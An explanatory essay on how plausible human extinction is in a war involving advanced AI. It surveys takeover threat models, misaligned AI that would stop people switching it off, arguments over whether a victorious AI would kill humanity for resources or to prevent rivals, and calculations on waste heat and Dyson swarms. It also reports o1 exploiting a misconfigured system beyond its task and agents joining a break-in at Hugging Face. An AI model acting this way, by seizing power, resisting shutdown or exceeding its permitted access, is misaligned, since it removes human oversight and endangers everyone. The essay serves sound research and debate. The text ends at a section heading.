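# How plausible is human extinction in a war involving advanced AI?

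## Three kinds of war and what counts as extinction

Human extinction through war means that an armed conflict or its aftermath leaves no human alive. Advanced AI means AI that can do most strategic, scientific and industrial work at least as well as people. It could be a weapon, a commander or one of the sides in such a war.

Armed forces already use much simpler systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions reports from Libya and Ukraine of lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person directing each strike. These weapons don't threaten the species. The worry is about far more capable systems, and it now appears outside the specialist literature. In September 2026, the news outlet Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which sorted experts' fears into two broad paths, people weaponizing extremely powerful AI and people losing control of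 it. Each path can lead to a different kind of war.

### Early history

The fear that a war could kill everybody is older than the fear of AI. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, a statement on the hydrogen bomb that ten scientists signed with him. Russell wrote the text, according to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, and Albert Einstein, who endorsed it, had died a few months before it appeared. The signatories thought the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of radioactive dust, which the new bombs threw into the upper air and which might spread an unknown distance. They feared "universal death", which they considered possible but not certain, and concluded that neither side could any longer take steps that would lead to military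 victory. Opinion has since shifted. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews possible causes of extinction in *Extinction of the human species* and judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause it directly, and that the most credible danger is smoke from burning cities.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, introduced thinking machines to the discussion. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) discussed the moral dilemmas such machines would raise, and by 2008 he had a full forecast of war. *The Artilect War* predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with minds vastly above the human level. "Cosmists" would want to build them. "Terrans" would fear that artilects might exterminate people as pests, and would plan a first strike before the machines existed, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists would anticipate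 this and arm themselves.

De Garis expected billions of deaths, a figure he got by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are very little evidence for a forecast. His reasoning about a first strike does not depend on the curve, though: people might kill each other on an enormous scale out of fear of a machine that had not yet done anything. Even his war does not end in extinction, which is what the Terrans are trying to prevent.

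### Who fights whom, and who can win

In a war between states, people set the aims on every side and AI does the planning, the fighting or both. A state or an alliance can win, or there can be no winner. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes a school of thought which holds that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could easily disarm all rivals and then keep them subdued. The winner might not be the state itself, since anyone inside it who controlled the superintelligence could use it to seize power.

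Research on AI and war has concentrated on the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that this focus is too narrow. They note that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 state-based conflicts for 2024, the most since its series begins in 1946, and that civil and proxy wars can draw in larger powers.

A war between humans and AI systems would require misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen. An AI with a drive to preserve itself would have reason to end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never switch it off. People keep deals with each other partly because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that balance might not exist between people and a sufficiently capable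 AI.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) analyses this case with the tools of international relations. Goldstein counts any large, sustained and violent conflict waged for some goal as war. The AI side could be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a corporation or government made up of different AI systems. It would not need its own state, because AI systems operating inside existing countries could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign, and they might later gain a state by winning in a weak one. People could win by disabling the machines, or the two sides could settle. If the AI side won outright, that would be an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI gains effectively all power, though a takeover can also happen without force.

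Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human levels of power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not be at war with humanity in any useful sense, just as people are not at war with the ants they step on. This restriction is sensible for a theory of war, but it leaves out an important case for the question of extinction, because AI could also wipe out humanity in a slaughter too one-sided to count as war.

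The remaining kind is a war between AI systems, with humans as bystanders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. It also warns that agents able to resolve human conflicts might still have harder conflicts of their own, much as adults can stop children fighting and yet fight each other. One AI system or a coalition would win, and humans could fare well only if the winner liked them or found them useful.

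Researchers disagree about whether such a war would last long enough to matter. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He argued that a few days' head start in building would make little difference to the AIs as a group but could win one of them a much larger share of resources, so neither side would be able to leave people what they need. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily.

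One kind of war can also turn into another. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies under pressure may deploy systems they do not fully control and give them more authority than they would in peacetime, just when mistakes are hardest to notice. A war between two governments could then become a war against the machines of one or both. They call this the most speculative part of their work.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

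Extinction is the death of every human, while mass death is the death of a large share of humanity, with survivors. Even when that share is very high, the number of survivors can be far from zero.

| Share of 8 billion people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 800 million |
| 99 percent | 80 million |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999 percent | fewer than one |

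Each extra nine divides the number of survivors by ten, and it takes ten nines to get below one person. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist who led a study of whether AI could kill everyone, uses the 99.99 percent case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. By that standard, the 8,000 in the fourth row might be enough. Percentages are a poor guide at this end of the scale, because whether the last survivors died would depend on the particular places where they lived.

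Extinction can also come long after the catastrophe that causes it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe need not kill everyone directly if it kills nearly everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leaves the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. The survivors, or remnant population, may recover or die out, so a definition of extinction needs a time limit. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of it. He also counts people as dead if an AI has altered them into very different people without their informed consent, and as alive if they agreed to live on as digital copies of their brains. This stretches ordinary usage, and his figures for deaths do not cover only biological deaths.

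No mass death in history has come near these levels worldwide. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their future, whether or not many of them die. A bloodless takeover could disempower humanity, while a nuclear war between states could kill billions and still leave the survivors in control. Writers often use one term for several of these outcomes. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for a group of views that includes permanent subjugation, and Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or the loss of control to others. "Existential risk", a common term in the field, covers extinction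 and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone who forecasts doom or existential catastrophe therefore may not be predicting that everyone will die.

### Deaths in the fighting and deaths afterwards

People can die in the fighting itself, including from famine and disease caused by the weapons, since these require no further decision by anyone. They can die later because the victor chooses to kill them. Or they can die because the victor doesn't care whether they live and builds things that make the Earth unlivable for them. The usual example is a rapid expansion of machine-run mining, energy and manufacturing after a victory, which could strip or overheat the environment that people depend on.

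Greenblatt uses slightly different categories. He groups killing that helps an AI keep power with the deaths from the takeover, and treats an active wish to kill people as a separate cause. But once the AI has effectively won, killing for either reason is a choice that depends on what the AI wants.

The stages matter because an AI's strength can affect the stage at which people die. Redwood Research expects a weaker AI to kill a larger fraction of people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble ensuring victory without doing so. A much stronger AI might win with hardly any deaths and decide afterwards what to do with the survivors. In a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in secure control could take as long as it liked to decide, even billions of years. Counting survivors when the fighting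 stops would therefore not show whether humanity will go extinct.

### A classification by intent

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, is the most systematic list of ways human extinction could happen. Critch and Tsimerman sort cases by whether the deaths result from an intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent belongs to states, other institutions, individuals, or AI itself. They exclude extinction through falling birth rates, but every other case fits under some heading, and a case that fits several goes under the first. They illustrate each heading with one story, which they don't intend as a prediction.

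| Who intends to kill | Story | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work and politics, farmland goes to solar panels and other equipment, and people starve | Most of those still alive die |
| States | Automated drone defences escalate into a global war | Almost everyone dies |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip | Most people die |
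| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations and then carry it out | Most people or all die |
| AI | Two AI systems win a global war with the help of human allies and build an economy that needs no people | The AI systems exterminate the survivors |

Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" broadly. They borrow from homicide law the idea that intent carries over, so if someone means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies, all the deaths count as intentional. Their category for states therefore includes wars in which no government wanted extermination. They don't give a separate scenario for a war purely between AI systems. If those systems meant only to destroy each other, the human deaths would presumably belong in the category where nobody intends to kill.

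The scheme also counts the death of "all or almost all" humans, which greatly limits what it shows about extinction. Only the AI story clearly ends with nobody left. The company's pathogens, for example, come with a vaccine for its own employees. The AI story is also useful because it passes through every outcome in turn: a large part of humanity dies in the war, the survivors live pleasantly under machines they cannot control, and extinction comes only when the machines no longer need them.

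### Where the views part

The main disagreements concern motive, limits on the fighting, and physical means. On motive, Soares thinks an AI with no concern for people would kill them for resources and to prevent rivals from emerging, and he doubts that an AI would come to care about them even slightly. Christiano and Greenblatt answer that sparing people would take so little of a victorious AI's resources that a slight concern for them could be enough to make it do so. Human victors may hate or fear the defeated, but unlike an AI, they have to live on the same planet.

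Motive matters less if the war escalates out of control. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would lack the shared limits that have kept some human wars from becoming total wars. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely, and no agreement protects any target or rules out any weapon. Others fear escalation between states whose machines react faster than their leaders can.

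Extinction would also require the last survivors to die, which may be impossible to bring about however hard a victor tried or however badly a war went. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

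## The view that a victorious AI would kill everyone

In their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI which defeated humanity would almost certainly go on to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, and Soares is its president. Their argument applies whether the AI beat humanity in a war, beat other AI systems, or took power without any fighting, but it doesn't cover human victors.

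The title's claim is conditional. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and today's poor understanding of AI. The book's online supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison, and whom a brilliant doctor might still save. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't mean to convey complete certainty, but they think by far the most likely outcome is that the AI would consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

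### What an indifferent victor would do with the Earth

Soares gave the reasoning step by step in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The argument covers only a victorious AI that is completely indifferent to human survival. His separate premise is that the AI would not have even a slight preference for keeping humans alive. He told commenters that without this premise, the post does not show that everyone will probably die.

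He starts from the fact that more energy and material would help with almost any aim. An AI whose aims had nothing to do with people would therefore use whatever it could reach, including the land, air and sunlight that people need. If it covered the farmland or blocked the sunlight, people would die as a side effect.

Soares rejects the objection that the Earth is such a tiny part of the Solar System that an AI could leave it alone and mine asteroids instead. He argues that the AI could use both, and that any resource is worth collecting if it yields more than is used up in collecting it. He thinks even living matter would pass this test. Working from memory, he estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area.

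If he is right, everything alive on Earth would provide about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an AI could use it only once. A patient victor would gain little from that. Soares supposes that the victor is in a hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and a small early gain in speed could let it reach a few more. The case seems stronger for land and sunlight, which an AI could use indefinitely and people can't live without.

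People might hope to survive by being useful to the AI. Soares compares their position with that of cows and horses. Humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more valuable than a cow. Horses lost their economic use when cars arrived, and their numbers fell steeply. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. A sufficiently capable AI could make better workers out of the atoms in human bodies, and after that only its liking for humans could protect them.

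Given the premise, this argument is hard to fault, because an agent that gives human survival no weight has no reason to make even a very small sacrifice for it. But it is doubtful whether the weight would be zero, and whether the AI would take so much of the Earth that nobody could live on what was left.

### Humans as a source of rivals

Soares adds a second motive, which would apply even if the Earth's resources were worthless. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might threaten the first. The victor could monitor everyone forever or kill them. Soares thinks killing them would be easier, since a monitoring system would have to catch clever people trying to defeat it.

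One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive, and that the AI would need similar security everywhere else anyway. This seems right for a victor with a large machine economy. The fear of rivals would matter most just after a narrow win, when the AI was still weak and people still had chip factories.

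Even then, fear of rivals explains mass death better than it explains extinction. An AI that feared rivals would have good reason to destroy data centres and chip factories, and perhaps to kill the people who could rebuild them. It would have much less reason to hunt down a few thousand survivors on remote islands, who could not build a superintelligence for generations, if ever. But an AI that took the Earth's resources could kill these survivors too, if it left the planet without sunlight or breathable air.

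### Yudkowsky's comparison with a rich man's gift

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) makes an argument similar to Soares's reply about the asteroids, but with numbers. He is answering people who want AI to be developed as fast as possible and think the size of the Solar System makes this safe. He imagines that a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of the energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Bernard Arnault, the head of a French luxury goods company, had a fortune of about 170 billion dollars at the time, and the same share of it is 77 dollars.

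Arnault could easily spare 77 dollars, but nobody would expect him to send it to a stranger who asked. He might spend it on something he wanted, but Yudkowsky says that this would be almost entirely because he wanted it and very little because he is rich. Even if Arnault gave away his fortune at random in 77-dollar gifts, it would run out after about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible uses for 77 dollars than that, so any particular one would still be unlikely to get the money.

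A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that everyone alive needs 800 billion watts in total, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore support them with the resources of one planet. Extra resources, even a whole galaxy, would not make an AI keep people alive if it didn't want to.

His share counts only the light that reaches the Earth. A gap in a shell of collectors would have to be larger, because the Sun is a broad disc and light from every part of it has to get through. In a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would take up about one part in 73,000 of the shell. Arnault's gift would then be about 2.3 million dollars, unless other collectors further out caught the light that missed the Earth. This is still very little for someone with 170 billion dollars, so the argument works just as well.

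An AI would trade sunlight to people only if they could use it to make more of what the AI valued than its own machines could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this result but points out that it assumes both countries' workers will continue to exist, and that it compares trading only with not trading, not with taking the other side's land. After cars came in, many horses were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth their feed.

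This argument assumes that some AI would want all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training for hard problems also rewards persistence, and his example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a hacking exercise, o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the program that handed over the answer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a much larger case, a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases are good evidence that AI systems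 will go to great lengths to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they would want all the energy of a star.

Yudkowsky has a more technical argument for this. Training could leave an AI with a hundred unplanned goals. If just one of them could always be met slightly better with a little more energy, the AI would have a reason to surround the Sun to collect its energy. A lazy AI would not be safe either, because it could build a hard-working successor to serve it. But one of those unplanned goals might concern the people who made the AI, which gives Yudkowsky's opponents some hope. Christiano thinks even a tiny preference of this kind would outweigh what the AI would give up by sparing them.

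### Why they doubt that slight concern would help

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the book's supplement, includes this among its central points, along with the claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

The fullest defence is in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that caring a little about nearly everything one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. Even if an AI ended up with millions of preferences, including one for people to live freely and have their wishes met, they argue that its other preferences would interfere with that one. Most people who want to protect nature would still remove parasites that eat animals alive,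 if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

The preference could also mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity to end. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and expect that an AI would not acquire the preference at all.

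This argument supports extinction less strongly than it appears to, because in several of the examples people survive but have a bad or strange future. A world stuck with the values of the 2020s, for instance, is a case of disempowerment, not extinction. The supplement says that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, but it means caring in a way that lets them flourish. The target for keeping some people alive is presumably wider.

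The disagreement is also partly about what counts as death. In his replies under the post, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but if it then built an improved imitation of humanity, he would say it had killed us. He was not confident that an AI would deny humanity a small future on a spare asteroid. He had given that possibility little thought because it matters much less to him than losing the rest of the universe.

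### How much industry it takes to overheat the Earth

The argument from indifference also depends on a physical mechanism by which a victor that gave no thought to people would make the whole Earth unlivable as a side effect of its other activities. Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's post, finds it far more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that people would die because of a Dyson sphere. Such growth could wreck the climate even without carbon emissions, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.

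The calculation is short. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. It reflects about 30 percent of this, absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and radiates the same amount back into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add the heat from technology to this balance. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to get rid of:

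new temperature ÷ old temperature = (1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

Temperatures here are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, and 1 percent more heat would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. Warming of 20 degrees would bring it to 308 kelvins, which is 308 ÷ 288 times its present temperature. The fourth power of this ratio is 1.31, so the added heat must equal 31 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or 3.7 × 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so energy use would have to double about 11 times, reaching about 1,800 times its present level.

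| Warming | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.4 percent | 80 | 6.4 |
| 5 degrees | 7 percent | 420 | 8.7 |
| 10 degrees | 15 percent | 860 | 9.8 |
| 20 degrees | 31 percent | 1,800 | 10.8 |
| 40 degrees | 68 percent | 4,000 | 12.0 |

The economy would have to double nearly nine times to warm the planet by 5 degrees, but only about three more times to warm it by 40. If growth continued at a steady rate, the exact amount of warming people could stand would hardly matter, because the heat would go from uncomfortable to deadly within a few doublings.

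The rate of growth matters far more. Balbi and Lingam find that at 1 percent growth a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An industry that doubled every year would warm the planet by 20 degrees in 11 years. No economy has ever grown that fast, but none has had factories that could build more factories without human workers.

The formula omits the extra water vapour in warmer air and the loss of reflective ice, both of which would add to the warming. Balbi and Lingam tested it against climate simulations of heat from industry in the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. An error of this size at 20 degrees would change the answer by less than one doubling. The formula also gives only the planet's final average temperature, which the oceans would delay by years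 near the surface and by centuries in the depths. At 20 degrees of average warming, much of the tropics would be deadly, but parts of the polar regions might still be cool enough for people, so this level would not necessarily cause extinction.

The amount of warming also depends heavily on the source of the energy. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only by being darker than the surface they cover. Even perfectly black panels would have to cover about 72 percent of the planet to warm it by 20 degrees, and by then people would have lost their farmland. To overheat the Earth, a victor would need nuclear power or energy beamed from space. The heavy hydrogen in the oceans could fuel enough fusion reactors to keep the planet 20 degrees warmer for millions of years.

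A victorious AI that was indifferent to people would eventually have its own reasons to stop expanding on Earth. Hot surroundings make machines harder to cool, and at some point building in space would take fewer resources. But the AI would decide when to stop based on what suited its machines, which can work at temperatures that kill people.

### How collectors around the Sun would affect the Earth

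Moving into space would avoid heating the Earth but could block its sunlight. The best-known design for a Dyson sphere comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which argues that a civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's energy. To collect that energy, the paper proposes taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of separate mirrors and solar collectors at about Mercury's present distance from the Sun.

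The plan relies on a feedback loop. Collectors supply the energy that lifts rock and metal off the planet, and the material becomes more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels and assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them
- a tenth of this energy goes into throwing material into space
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors
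- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.

On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors could lift enough material in five years to build roughly 670 square kilometres more. Six of these five-year rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. In their own, more careful calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

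The collectors would orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which would put them between the Sun and the Earth. Their total area would equal that of a sphere with that radius, so if none overlapped they would block all of the Earth's sunlight. If they were scattered at random, many would overlap and about 37 percent of the light would get through, though an AI that wanted the energy would have reason to close the gaps. People would notice almost nothing for most of the schedule, because nearly all of the dimming would come in the last few years.

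Soares says the biosphere would freeze. This may be too simple, because the swarm would radiate its waste heat as infrared, and some of that would warm the Earth. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so without sunlight harvests would fail everywhere, and survivors would need to grow food under artificial light or find another source.

The schedule is not a forecast, because it depends on fully automated mining and manufacturing that nobody has yet built, and above all on the five-year cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works at all, since exponential growth would complete the work in a few cycles. If they are right, an indifferent victor could darken the Earth within decades, but people might survive for much of that time.

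### A model in which growing AI numbers are enough

So far the argument has depended on what the AI wants. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a mathematical model that leaves this out. They modelled two populations, humans and AI systems, to study which kinds of AI behaviour spread by natural selection, though the model is not about war.

The AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. An instance can spend some of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spend everything on copying itself. Helping slows down the copying. It can still pay, because from time to time a failure hits all instances of the same type at once, and people may then repair the ones that helped them before the others. Helpfulness works like insurance. If people always know which instances have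 helped, the best share of helpful behaviour for a type of AI is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × a/h

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, *c* is the share of an instance's resources that helping uses, *a* is the AI's ability to repair itself, and *h* is the repair that people can offer each instance. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. If a failure occurs once in 50 generations and helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources, the best share is 20 percent for an AI that can't repair itself. It falls to zero once the AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can.

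People can do only so much repair work, so when the number of AI instances doubles, each can expect half as much help. *h* then falls and the insurance is worth less. Eventually it is worth nothing and helpful behaviour dies out, without any change in the technology or any decision by anyone. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then shrinks towards zero, given some further assumptions. The AI population must be able to grow without human help, and faster than the human population would grow on its own. Self-serving AI activity must also harm people, and the harm must increase with the number of AI instances per person until it outweighs natural human population growth.

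The model's result depends heavily on its assumption about harm. The model doesn't explain how the harm comes about, whether through land, heat or anything else, so it gives no independent evidence that a growing AI population would kill people. It is more informative about whether slight concern for people would last. An AI population might start out with some helpful behaviour and still lose it, because instances that helped people would copy themselves more slowly than those that didn't. Lo and Zhao describe their results as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts".

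Small changes to the assumptions alter the outcome. If one repair can serve every instance, as a software patch does, growth in the AI population no longer reduces the help each instance gets from humans, and chance can decide the result. In 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point, humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent. Early failures tended to help humans by slowing the growth of the AI population. If the AI cannot repair itself at all, the human population never shrinks to zero, because the AI population collapses as the humans who repair it disappear.

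An AI side that had just won a war against humanity would probably not depend on people for repairs. The rest of the model relies on natural selection, which needs different types that compete. A coalition of many AI systems could lose its concern for people through such selection. If a single AI won, as Soares expects, it would have no competitors and could keep whatever concern it had.

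## The view that a victorious AI would leave at least some people alive

Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt largely accept that a victor with no reason to keep people alive would kill them during its industrial expansion. But they argue that sparing people would take so few resources that a very weak reason could be enough. Christiano made the case in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Shulman, who has long written about the consequences of advanced AI, agreed almost entirely. Neither is optimistic about an AI takeover. Christiano thinks it could well involve billions of deaths, but he says the indifference argument explains this poorly.

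### What it would cost to spare humanity

Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He points out that societies willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most people think don't exist.

For a victorious AI, the disadvantage of sparing people is almost entirely delay. Expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so an AI that preserved it would have to expand more slowly. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano adds that if AI progress is as sudden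 as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the delay should shrink to hours or days.

A month matters to an AI with plans for billions of years because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Light that leaves the Solar System today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Measured in today's distances, this limit closes in by one light year every year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost is three times as large as the fall in distance:

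share lost per year = 3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one part in 5.5 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord gives almost the same figure, about one part in 5 billion a year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | one part in a trillion |
| 1 month | one part in 66 billion |
| 1 year | one part in 5.5 billion |
| 5.5 years | one part in a billion |

Christiano's range therefore covers any delay between two days and five and a half years, and a month falls comfortably inside it.

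The Solar System is worth almost nothing compared with what an AI would lose by delay. Suppose the AI can reach roughly 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The Sun is then one part in 10²¹ of the total, while a month's delay loses the AI about 15 billion stars. A patient AI could let people keep the Sun for good and lose far less than it would by waiting a month for them.

The delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. On the waste heat figures given earlier, an AI that let the Earth warm by 40 degrees could run 50 times as much industry there as one that stopped at 1 degree, a lead of 5.6 doublings. If industry doubled every month and could grow as fast in space as on Earth, the careful AI would fall behind by less than half a year and lose one part in 12 billion. If it doubled every year, the delay would be 5.6 years and the loss about one part in a billion. Greenblatt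 thinks an AI would probably lose less than a billionth by leaving the Earth undamaged, and this seems right so long as the doubling time is a year or less. The assumption that industry could grow as fast in space is more doubtful, at least early on, when everything would have to be launched from the ground.

### Leaving the Earth its sunlight

The victor would eventually want the Sun's energy too. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors at Mercury's distance, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. If the Sun were a point, a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit would take up only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere of collectors, and a ring left open all year would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

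The gap has to be larger because the Sun is a broad disc. Mercury orbits at 39 percent of the Earth's distance from the Sun, so a gap there needs a radius equal to 61 percent of the Sun's radius plus 39 percent of the Earth's, or about 429,000 kilometres.

| | Sun as a point | Sun as a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows the Earth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ring that stays clear all year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

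With the ring, the AI would lose about 0.7 percent of the Sun's output, but it would not need one. A ring would also be hard to maintain, because every freely orbiting collector would cross the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each trip around the Sun. It would be simpler for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Sun and the Earth, so that the AI lost only the light passing through the moving gap. Only about one part in 30,000 of that light would hit the Earth, and collectors farther out could catch nearly all of the rest. This would reduce the loss to roughly what it would be if the Sun were a point.

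Time is again the better measure for an AI in a hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would need six hours of collecting. Leaving the full ring open would add less than three minutes to that, and leaving only the moving gap open would add about a third of a second.

But a gap alone would not be enough. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, about two thirds of the energy the collectors catch ends up as heat, which they have to radiate away. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would absorb nearly as much heat from them as it now does from sunlight. With sunlight still coming through the gap, the simple heat formula gives warming of more than 50 degrees. The formula is crude at this scale, but the planet would clearly be too hot. The AI would have to point its radiators elsewhere or put a heat screen near the Earth. Either would take few resources, but the AI would have to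 do it deliberately and keep it up for as long as people were to survive.

### Concern left over from training

None of this gives an AI a reason to spare anyone, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault. Christiano replies that there are many ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. Preferences form messily in people, and presumably in AI systems too, and an AI in training deals with people constantly. He says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology in which an AI would be very likely not to care at all.

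Christiano also argues from the human case, since people are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed. People care somewhat about creatures that have no power over them, and he estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. This concern evolved without anyone intending it, whereas developers train AI to do things people like and to imitate people who are often kind. Yudkowsky lists many peculiarities of human history that may have produced kindness, and takes them as a sign that it is rare. Christiano concludes the opposite, because if many unrelated causes push towards kindness, other minds will probably have some causes of their own.

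One example makes it hard to defend near-certainty that a trait is absent, though it can't establish how common the trait is. A millionth is also tens of thousands of times larger than the loss from a month's delay, so an AI could be much less kind than people and still accept that loss.

Soares answered that an AI which liked something about people might prefer an improved version of them. Christiano thinks the comparison with human kindness supports the opposite conclusion. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures strongly objected, most people would try to help them differently, and they could avoid killing them without a complete theory of what the creatures ought to want. During this exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would warp existing people rather than kill them.

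The risk of extinction depends heavily on whether the AI cares about the particular people who exist or about having something human-like around. If it cares about existing people, it might change them in ways they would hate, but there would still be people. An AI that wants something human-like around could kill everyone and consider the replacements an improvement.

### Slight concern and a slight share of resources

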